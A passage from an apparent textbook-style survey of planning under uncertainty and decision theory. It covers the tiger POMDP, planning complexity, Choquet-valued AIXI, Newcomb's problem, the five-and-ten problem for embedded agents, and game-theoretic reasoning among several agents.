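0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

before the cost of listening. An agent that simply acted on the most probable state would open the door and lose on average. If it listens again and hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to

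0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is worth about 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. Two listens have cost 2, which leaves 4.7. If the second sound had come from the right, the two would have cancelled out and the probability would have returned to 0.5.

The best policy also depends on how many actions remain. Let *p* be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one action remaining, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and listening is worth −1, so the agent should open that door only if *p* is above 0.9. With two actions remaining, it should listen first whatever it believes. If it opened a door instead, the tiger would move, and the agent would know too little to open another on its last turn. An agent that starts with *p* at 0.5 and two actions remaining will listen both times.

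If the problem goes on indefinitely, later rewards count for less, and listening is correct 85% of the time, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five. At 85%, a lead of two is better than three, even though a third agreeing sound would raise the value of opening the door from 6.7 to 9.4 and listening again reduces the reward by only 1. The third sound may disagree, and waiting for it delays the next round. If there were only one round and no discount, a lead of three would be better.

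Kaelbling and colleagues describe the general pattern with *policy trees*, which specify a first action, a second action for each observation, and so on. A tree's value in a belief state is the weighted average of its values in the individual states. With two states, its value plotted against *p* is a straight line, and the best achievable value is the upper edge of all such lines. This edge is convex, so it never rises above a straight line between any two of its points, and the agent tends to do worse when it is uncertain. Gathering information is worthwhile as long as the improvement in value exceeds the cost. (Phil, the politician in the earlier example, has the same kind of reason for commissioning a poll.)

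The tiger problem has 27 two-step policy trees, and only five of them are best for some belief. It has more than 14 million four-step trees, so a planner needs a way to discard the useless ones early.

### What this costs in computation

With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ sets of states. Five features give 32 states and more than four billion sets. Haslum and Jonsson show that if a plan without observation exists, there is one with no more steps than there are sets, because a longer plan would return to a set it had already reached.

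Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) finished the main classification for plans that must reach the goal with probability 1. "Complete" in the table means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

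| What the planner faces | Deciding whether a plan exists | What the class allows |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory |
| Unpredictable actions, full observation | EXP-complete | Exponential time |
| Uncertain state, no observation | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory |
| Uncertain state, partial observation | 2-EXP-complete | Doubly exponential time |

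Haslum and Jonsson proved the result for no observation, and Rintanen proved the one for partial observation. Partial observation can only make goals easier to reach, since an agent can ignore what it sees. But it makes planning harder in the worst case, because the planner must consider branching plans as well as track sets of possible worlds.

The problem becomes undecidable if a plan only has to succeed with a given probability below 1, such as 0.9. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for planning without observation, and Rintanen notes that it follows for partial observation too. No algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists, because a longer plan may have a higher probability of success and there is no general limit on how long it might need to be. When success has to be certain, the planner only needs to know which states are possible, not how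 probable they are, and there are finitely many sets of possible states.

A limit on the number of steps makes the probabilistic problem decidable again. If a POMDP's states are listed individually and the horizon is no greater than the number of states, deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact POMDP algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, although an approximate method had found a very good solution to a corridor problem with 89 states.

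These are worst-case results, and some problems are much easier. The tiger problem has infinitely many possible belief states, yet an agent can follow the best long-run policy just by tracking how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Haslum and Jonsson found that the complexity of planning without observation drops to PSPACE-complete if every feature is either known or independent of the others, and every action keeps it that way.

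Son and Baral use a similar idea to save computation. Their approximations record each feature only as true, false or unknown, so n features give 3ⁿ belief states. With five features, a planner has 243 belief states to deal with instead of about four billion. Son and Baral prove that the conclusions their approximations reach are correct, but the approximations leave out connections between features. In Bonanno's example of two lights that are either both on or both off, the planner would record each light as unknown and could not infer the state of one from a camera image of the other.

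Planning gets even harder when an agent has to track what other agents believe about each other, but Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber show that the problem is decidable if the actions' preconditions don't refer to beliefs.

### Futures that a hypothesis leaves undescribed

Every probability distribution so far has added up to 1, but in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent whose probabilities add up to less. The agent is AIXI, a theoretical model that Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers many hypotheses about its environment, each given by a program, and assigns more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs predict the beginning of a history and then produce no further output. For example, a program might assign probability 0.5 to one continuation and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.2 unassigned. No algorithm can identify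 all the programs that do this, so AIXI cannot exclude them, and its own probabilities also add up to less than 1.

The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Death ends the history, so the utility function has to rate histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, the hypothesis doesn't specify how to divide the 0.2 among the possible continuations, so every division is allowed. The agent's beliefs then form a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

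An agent with a credal set needs a different way of calculating expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. If ν is the incomplete probability and the utility *u* is never negative, the integral is

∫ ν(u ≥ x) dx, with x running from 0 upward.

For each number *x*, one takes the probability that the hypothesis assigns to getting at least *x*, and then adds these up over all *x*. Suppose the continuation with probability 0.5 has utility 100 and the one with probability 0.3 has utility 20, and nothing else can happen. For *x* up to 20, both outcomes are good enough. The probability that one or the other occurs is 1, even though the separate figures add up to only 0.8, so this part contributes 20 × 1 = 20. Between 20 and 100 only the better outcome is good enough, which contributes 80 × 0.5 = 40. The total is 60. In general, with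 two outcomes,

value = low + (high − low) × ν(high).

The 0.3 doesn't appear in this calculation. Assigning all the missing probability to the worse outcome gives the same result, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. More generally, for the incomplete probabilities that Wyeth and Hutter consider, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set.

If the missing 0.2 is instead the probability of death, and death has utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 56. A third option is to rescale the stated probabilities to add up to 1, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as the most common proposal for filling the gap. The probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected utility is 70.

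How an agent interprets the end of a history can change which policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment where action 1 brings a reward of 1 and action 2 a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2. The weight of a reward at step *t* is 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the agent treats the end as death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so action 1 is better. Under the Choquet integral, the agent instead assumes the worst continuation. Since no reward in this environment is below 1, it counts on at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The chance of the higher reward adds 1/3, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is better than always taking action 1.

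When the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation adds no reward, just like death. The values differ again when rewards can be negative. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found earlier that agents with only negative rewards behave suicidally, because death ends their losses. The Choquet integral removes this incentive where the probability is merely missing, because it assigns that probability to the worst continuation.

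Wyeth and Hutter also find that, under suitable conditions, an algorithm can approximate the Choquet value from below as closely as one likes, which isn't generally possible for expected utilities under the death interpretation. They acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and equating the two seems hard to justify for most planners. A robot that might be destroyed can include destruction in its model as a state with its own probability and utility. If some probability is still missing, it more plausibly reflects a limitation of the model than a further danger.

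## Causal, evidential and logical meanings of "if I did this"

The planners described so far could take the probability P(w | π) in the expected utility formula directly from their models. The parcel robot, for example, assigns probability 0.3 to the door being locked whether it pushes or goes round, because its choice neither affects the lock nor is evidence about it. But an act can be evidence about something it doesn't affect. In such cases, a planner's decision may depend on how it interprets "if I did this".

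### Acts as evidence and acts as causes

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a parasite that attracts people to cats and also makes them unwell. A woman is deciding whether to pet a kitten. She would enjoy it, but infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so petting it would be evidence that she has the parasite. Suppose that 25% of people are infected, and that 75% of infected people and 25% of uninfected people would pet the kitten. She then has the parasite with probability 0.5 if she pets it and 0.1 if she doesn't. Suppose also that petting the kitten has a value of 5 and having the parasite has a value of −40.

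*Evidential decision theory*, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses these conditional probabilities. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. Petting the kitten is worth 5 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, and leaving it alone is worth −0.1 × 40 = −4, so she should leave it alone. *Causal decision theory* keeps the probability of infection at 0.25 for both acts, because petting a kitten doesn't infect anyone. Petting is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 and leaving it alone is worth −10, so she should pet it.

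Everitt and colleagues write the two rules for an act *a*, a result *e* and a hidden state *s* that can influence both. Here *s* is whether she has the parasite.

- evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)
- causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The sums run over the hidden states, and the rules differ only in the last factor. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. To *intervene* on an act is to delete the arrows that lead into it, set it to *a*, and follow the effects along the remaining arrows. In this example, intervening deletes the arrow from the parasite to the petting, so the petting no longer carries any information about the parasite.

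The earliest versions of causal decision theory used counterfactuals instead of graphs. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an essay first published in 1978, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. Their formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · u(O)

where A □→ O means "if A were done, O would result". The usual test for such a statement is whether O holds in the nearest world where A is done.

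This formula needs a definite answer to what would happen, and chance can prevent there being one. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines someone selling, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land, so that "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both then have probability zero, the bet has value zero, and buying it looks as good as refusing. David Lewis avoided this in 1981 by using *dependency hypotheses*, each of which specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does:

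U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A & K)

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and each K can specify chances. Here, if the agent buys the bet, K gives a 50% chance each of losing $99 and losing $100, so buying is worth −$99.50. Gallow shows that this sum agrees with Gibbard and Harper's formula whenever there is a definite answer to what would happen, given modest assumptions about outcomes.

The word "causal" can mislead here. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes two buttons, either of which will improve the world if someone presses it today. Only the first press counts, and Mary is certain to press her button this evening. An agent who presses the other button now will therefore cause the improvement. But if the agent cares only that the world improves, pressing is no better than not pressing. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives this answer, because the world would improve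 either way. A rule that told the agent to cause as much good as possible would wrongly favor pressing.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969. A player has a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. She believes that the forecast is correct with probability 0.99, whichever choice she makes, and that she can no longer change it.

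| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under the evidential rule,

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under the causal rule, the probability *p* that the million is there must be the same for both acts, since neither act affects it:

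- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Both boxes are worth exactly 1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

With these prizes, the evidential rule favours one box even if the predictor is much less accurate, as long as its forecasts are correct more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with a similar structure are therefore fairly common. For example, employers try to predict whether a job applicant will be trustworthy, and someone trying to predict what a computer program will do may be able to read its source code.

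The main argument for taking both boxes is that doing so *dominates* taking one. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Kment adds a related argument. If the player could look inside the opaque box, she would want to take both, whatever she saw. She knows this in advance, so it seems she should do now what she would do with more information.

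One-boxers reply that dominance reasoning is reliable only if the act makes no difference to how probable the states are. Everyone accepts some restriction of this kind. For example, a student can't conclude that she shouldn't study merely because she would prefer to have had the free time whether she passes or fails. Two-boxers require only that the states be causally independent of the act, as the contents of the box are, while one-boxers require them to be evidentially independent too.

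The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Over many games, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the groups had different opportunities, since almost all the one-boxers faced a full box and almost all the two-boxers an empty one. Among players who faced a full box, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more. Similarly, people in the kitten example who leave the kitten alone are better off on average, even though leaving it alone doesn't cure them.

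Evidentialists have a standard answer to examples like the kitten. The parasite presumably works by making people want to pet cats, and the woman can notice that desire before she decides. Once she has taken it into account, petting the kitten gives her no further evidence about the parasite, so the evidential rule allows it too. This answer depends on her being able to detect the desire. It is also hard to apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have foreseen the player's whole deliberation, including how she would respond to noticing her own inclinations.

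Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

The causal answer also requires a particular reading of "if I took one box". People sometimes reason backwards from a supposed act to its causes. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who would have gone to bed at 10 instead of midnight if he had got up at 6 instead of 8. On a similar reading, if the player took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. The article allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a conditional that excludes such reasoning. But that leaves open why a person should use their conditional to make decisions, and facts about English usage don't settle the question.

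### When the past determines the act

Arif Ahmed describes bets in which holding the past fixed seems plainly mistaken. Kment discusses one in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. Let Q be the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that she won't raise her arm now.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
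| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Q concerns only the laws and the past, which she can't affect, so the causal rule assigns it the same probability *q* for both acts. Raising her arm is worth 11*q* − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11*q* − 10. Raising it is therefore worth 9 more whatever *q* is, and it also dominates. But she knows beforehand that if she raises her arm, Q was false and she loses a dollar, while if she keeps it down, Q was true and she wins one. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep her arm down, which means that causal independence isn't enough to make dominance reasoning reliable.

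Kment's diagnosis concerns the nearest world. If she is in fact going to keep her arm down, the nearest world in which she raises it, on Lewis's account, has the same past up to shortly before the act and then a small violation of the actual laws. She is therefore comparing worlds that she knows to be ruled out. Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed everything her decision doesn't causally affect, including both the laws and the past. She should then evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible given those facts. The result combines the two theories:

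U(A) = d · V(A if determined) + (1 − d) · U(A if not determined)

Here *d* is the probability that facts outside the agent's influence determine her act, given that those facts leave A possible. The first term uses the evidential rule and the second uses the causal rule.

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past determines her choice, Kment's rule gives a value of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. If she is certain that it doesn't, the values are 500,000 and 501,000. Under this rule, what she should take therefore depends on her belief about determinism, even though the boxes and the predictor are the same. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, and that the predictor is equally accurate with or without determinism, taking one box has the higher value once she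 gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%.

A critic can object that the rule makes too much of a tiny difference. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gave her eventual choice a probability of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. The values stay at 500,000 and 501,000 throughout, then change abruptly when she becomes certain that the past settles her choice. Kment replies that the jump follows from assessing each act on the assumption that it is possible. If the past leaves both acts possible, this assumption gives her no evidence about the box. If the past allows only one act, assuming that taking one box is possible amounts to assuming that she takes it, which is strong evidence of a full box. Someone who finds the jump absurd could still take it as a reason to doubt that acts should be assessed on this assumption.

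James Joyce has defended causal decision theory by arguing that an agent whose act is already determined isn't really facing a choice, so she should consider only the possibility that it isn't determined. Kment responds with another bet. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. On Joyce's reasoning, an agent who is almost certain of determinism would ignore that possibility and bet against it to win a dollar, which few people would do.

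### An agent that knows its own program

Determinism is a debatable hypothesis about people, but it is often a plain description of how a computer program works, since the program's output follows from its code and its input. This doesn't matter for a chess program, because its model covers only the board and its own move enters the model from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses *embedded agents*, which are part of the world they reason about. If such an agent has a complete model of the world, the model includes the agent's own program and therefore what the agent is going to do.

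The evidential formula then breaks down. If the agent is certain that it won't do A, then P(A) = 0, and

P(O | A) = P(O & A) / P(A) = 0/0

which has no value. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action some probability above zero. Their agent in fact follows a fixed policy, so they accept that the model is wrong about the agent itself.

Nearest worlds don't help either. There is a possible world in which a person drops a vase that she actually kept hold of, but there is none in which a given program produces a different output on the same input. Supposing that it does is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. Such suppositions are called *logical counterfactuals*, or counterpossibles. They aren't obviously meaningless. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that we can say how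 internet encryption would fail if certain hard computational problems turned out to be easy, and that this would still seem right if someone proved that they were hard. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we can't use logic alone to distinguish sensible counterpossibles from absurd ones.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong in about the simplest decision there is. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It is a program that knows its own code and the code of its universe:

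```
Agent:     search for a proof of a sentence of the form
           "if Agent = 5 then Universe = x, and
            if Agent = 10 then Universe = y"
           if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
           otherwise, return 10

Universe:  return whatever Agent returns
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes five, although one would expect it to find no proof that five is better and so to take ten.

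The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any proof system that can express ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The theorem's proof uses a sentence L, which can always be constructed in arithmetic, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove "if L is provable, then P". It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, so it can prove P. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it can prove "if L is provable, then P is provable". By assumption, it can also prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Together, these prove "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can now prove that L is provable, and P follows.

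For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if Agent = 5 then Universe = 5, and if Agent = 10 then Universe = 0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof of P, or of some other sentence in which five comes out ahead. Either way, it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
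5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this from the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and P is true. But "if I take ten, I get nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More thinking won't correct the problem, because the agent found the proof by thinking for longer.

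The program is rigged, since it returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 otherwise. A fairer one would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to and then take the better action. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with a program that does the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on working out what the universe does. Once the universe is complicated enough, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

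Giving the agent some uncertainty about itself often doesn't help. If it is 95% certain that it is in the five-and-ten problem, it can still reason the same way within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give an action a positive probability for the wrong reason. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, since a damaged agent does many foolish things. If this expectation is why it turns left, its reasoning is circular, even if its probabilities are accurate.

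People have no difficulty taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent does when it works out the consequences of an action it won't take. They say they aren't predicting that future machines will get stuck on such choices.

### Acting against a proof

One repair is to take the agent out of its world before asking what would happen, as McCarthy and Hayes did with their automata. In the five-and-ten problem, this means replacing the agent inside the universe program with the number 5 and then with the number 10. The results are 5 and 10, and the agent no longer has to prove anything about itself. But this is a causal intervention, so it gives the causal answer when something else in the world depends on the same program, such as a predictor that has run a copy of it. It also assumes someone has already identified which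 part of the world is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant remark that whoever writes down a decision problem does this without noticing, while an agent inside the world has to work out which part it is.

A different repair keeps the agent in the world and adds a rule that if the agent ever finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. This is sometimes called playing chicken with the universe. If the proof system proves only truths, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false.

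The rule blocks the argument above at step 2. From the supposition that P is provable, the system can no longer conclude that the agent returns 5. It would first have to show that the new rule doesn't apply, which means showing that there is no proof that the agent won't take the $10. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so showing that a statement has no proof would show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. With the rule in place, the agent takes the $10.

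One objection is that the rule can be evaded through something that merely accompanies the action. Suppose the agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and there is a proof that it will picture only 5. If it took 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts the proof, so anything would follow from its taking 10. But the same two facts also prove that it won't take 10. An agent that checks every proof would find that one and take 10. An agent with a limited search could miss it, so the objection has some force against any agent that could be built.

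The rule has other limitations. It doesn't cover an agent that is merely 99.9% sure it won't do something. It also depends on the agent's premises being true. If somebody got the robot at the high-security door to accept a false premise implying that it would never push the door while it was locked, the rule would make the robot push the door and jam it. And the rule only removes one way of reaching bad conclusions about actions the agent won't take, without explaining what makes a conclusion about such an action correct.

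### Exploring at random

An agent can also learn what its actions do by occasionally trying each one. With *epsilon-exploration*, it takes a random action with some small probability, epsilon. Every action then has a positive probability, so the evidential formula always has a value, and an agent that faces similar choices often enough can base its expectations on experience. In the five-and-ten problem, it would eventually take the $10 and see what it got.

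The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it learned from it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one. This is a version of playing chicken that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

Reasoning about "if I did this" is difficult because an unpredictable action can have different consequences from the same action done as a matter of policy. In one example, an agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. A single random theft might go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but an agent of the kind that steals wouldn't get the job.

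The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor always foresees what the agent normally does but never foresees its exploration. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,000,000. When it explores and takes both, it gets $1,001,000, so it learns that taking both is better and switches. The predictor foresees the new habit, so the agent now normally gets $1,000. When it explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, so it never switches back. Exploration accurately shows the agent what happens when it departs from its habit, but not what happens when the habit changes.

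Exploration also requires that similar situations recur and that the agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that explored by pushing the high-security door while it was locked would learn something about the door but wouldn't get another chance to open it.

### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein consider changing what the agent intervenes on. When an agent intervenes on its physical action in a causal graph, only things downstream of that action change. But if a predictor has run the same program as the agent, the prediction and the action are both outputs of one algorithm and can't differ. The agent could therefore intervene on the algorithm's output instead, changing it everywhere the algorithm is computed. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at this idea independently, and it is one of the main ideas in what Dai called updateless decision theory. In 2017,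 Yudkowsky and Soares presented a version called *functional decision theory*, which says an agent should ask what would happen if the mathematical function that determines its decision had a different output.

The three kinds of supposition give different combinations of answers. The table assumes that the predictor makes its prediction by running the player's program and that the parasite does not affect which function the woman's decision computes.

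| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | The kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | It learns that it does A | One box | Leave it alone |
| Causal | Something sets its action to A | Both boxes | Pet it |
| Functional | Its decision function outputs A | One box | Pet it |

Many people find the last combination attractive, but it depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor reached 99% accuracy from statistics about players' ages and professions, without modelling how they decide, changing the function's output wouldn't change the prediction. A functional decision theorist would then have reason to take both boxes, even though the predictor is just as accurate.

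Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to making the idea precise. An agent first needs a graph that shows which physical processes carry out its algorithm, so it would have to recognise copies that are written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. The graph must also represent programs that only partly match the agent. If a program does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph needs to link it to both the agent's algorithm and a separate source of randomness.

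The agent must also know how changing one algorithm's output affects other algorithms. The effect is clear for a program that contains a copy of the agent, but unclear for one that uses a rough model of the agent, or one that doesn't refer to the agent but whose output tends to match the agent's. People can investigate the influences in a causal graph by experiment, but they can't run an experiment in which a program violates the laws of logic.

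Their other attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. Given the code of the agent and the environment, it considers the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and takes the first one for which it can prove "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results". In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the $10 outcome. It can't prove that taking five leads to $10, but it can prove that taking ten does, so it takes ten.

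This order of search protects the agent from spurious proofs about itself. If the system could prove that the agent won't take some action, it could also prove that taking the action leads to any outcome, including the best one. Unless the agent had already found another action leading to the best outcome, it would find this second proof and take the action, contradicting the first. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or the system has no proof ruling out any of its actions. In effect, the search order builds in the rule about acting against a proof.

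The protection doesn't extend to reasoning about other programs. Suppose a program can choose "low", worth 1, "medium", worth 2, or "high", worth 3, and it always chooses "low". Someone uses the proof search to find out what the program should have done. Because it can be proved that the program never chooses "medium", it can also be proved that choosing "medium" would yield 3. If the search reaches "medium" before "high", it returns "medium".

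No computer can carry out this search in full either, because no computer can always determine whether a sentence has a proof. Soares and Fallenstein can accept this, because they want a definition of the best action and not a practical method. A more serious problem for them is that the search needs a proof of exactly what an action leads to. There may be no such proof if the outcome depends on chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. To calculate an expected utility instead, the agent would need the probability of each outcome given that its program returns something it doesn't return, which again means dividing zero by zero. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that there may be no satisfactory general way to assign those probabilities.

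## Outcomes that depend on other agents

When several agents act at once, the next state depends on all their actions:

next state = T(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

A planner controls only one of these actions. Each combination of the other agents' actions gives a possible next state, so the planner's own action leads to a set of possible states. With ten other agents who have three actions each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

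A designer can't always build this function from rules for each agent acting alone. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, mentions two agents who try to open a door from opposite sides at the same time. Either might succeed alone, but together they may hold it shut.

If the planner knows the others' policies, it can treat them as part of its surroundings. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call the result the agent's *personal environment*, and planning in it is an ordinary one-agent problem. Usually the planner doesn't know the policies. Other agents also differ from the weather in that they may choose according to what they expect the planner to do. (A planner can even treat its own later self as another agent, which is a later topic.)

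### Worst case, forecast and equilibrium

Suppose the planner chooses A or B while another agent chooses L or R, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first, then the other agent's.

| | Other plays L | Other plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays A | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Planner plays B | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |

Worst-case reasoning uses only the planner's own payoffs. A could yield a payoff of 0, while B guarantees at least 2, so the planner picks B. Choosing at random wouldn't raise this guarantee. If the planner plays A with probability q, its average payoff against R is 2(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.

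A planner with a forecast can compare the average value of each action instead. If it expects L with probability 0.8, A is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and B is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so it picks A. It should switch to B if the probability of L falls below 2/3.

Equilibrium reasoning also uses the other agent's payoffs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Here the other agent does best with R against A and with L against B, while the planner does best with A against L and with B against R. One of them would gain by switching in every cell, so both must randomise in equilibrium. If the planner plays A with probability q, the other agent expects 1 − q from L and q from R. It is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q must be 1/2. Similarly, the other agent must play L with probability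 2/3, because only then are A and B equally good for the planner. The planner's average payoff is then 8/3, or about 2.67.

The forecast is risky if the other agent can work out how the planner will use it. An agent that has played L 80% of the time may realise that the planner will now play A, and switch to R. Worst-case reasoning avoids this risk but can be too pessimistic. If the other agent expects B, it will play L, and the planner will get 3.

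The equilibrium also gives the planner no positive reason to mix evenly, because A, B and every mixture of them are worth the same to it when the other agent plays L with probability 2/3. Even mixing matters only because it leaves the other agent without a better reply. If the other agent plays R, the even mix averages 1, which is less than B guarantees. So a planner that knows the other agent's payoffs but not how it reasons can't assume that the other agent will follow the equilibrium.

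### What an agent can ensure

Worst-case reasoning also applies to goals that are either met or not. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, has a formula for it:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ

This means that the agents in group C have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do. In the game above, the planner alone can ensure a payoff of at least 2, but not 3. Together, the two agents can ensure that the planner gets 4.

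A group of agents can ensure outcomes that no member can ensure alone. If a table is too heavy for one robot to lift, two robots can ensure that it goes up by lifting together, but either one can ensure that it stays down by not lifting.

Having a good reply to everything the other agents might do is weaker than being able to ensure a result. Suppose the planner wants to avoid regret, which means finding out afterwards that its other action would have turned out better. Action A avoids regret if the others play L, and action B avoids it if they play R. Neither action avoids it in both cases, so the planner can't ensure that it will have no regret.

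Ignorance has a similar effect. Whichever state the high-security door is in, some sequence of actions will open it, but an agent that can't inspect the lock doesn't know which sequence to use. Bolander therefore requires policies to be *uniform*, which means the agent does the same thing in any two situations it can't tell apart.

STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describe what an agent actually does. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began this line of work in the 1980s. At each moment in a branching tree, the choices open to an agent divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. By choosing, the agent limits the future to one group, which makes precise the earlier idea that actions are package deals. An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history in the group it has chosen. The *deliberative* version adds that φ must be false in some history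 through that moment, which excludes outcomes that were already settled.

If the planner plays B, it sees to it, in this sense, that its payoff is at least 2. If the other agent then plays L, the planner gets 3, but it hasn't seen to it that it gets 3, because the other agent could still have played R. Nobody sees to it that the planner gets at least 0, since that was certain whatever the agents did.

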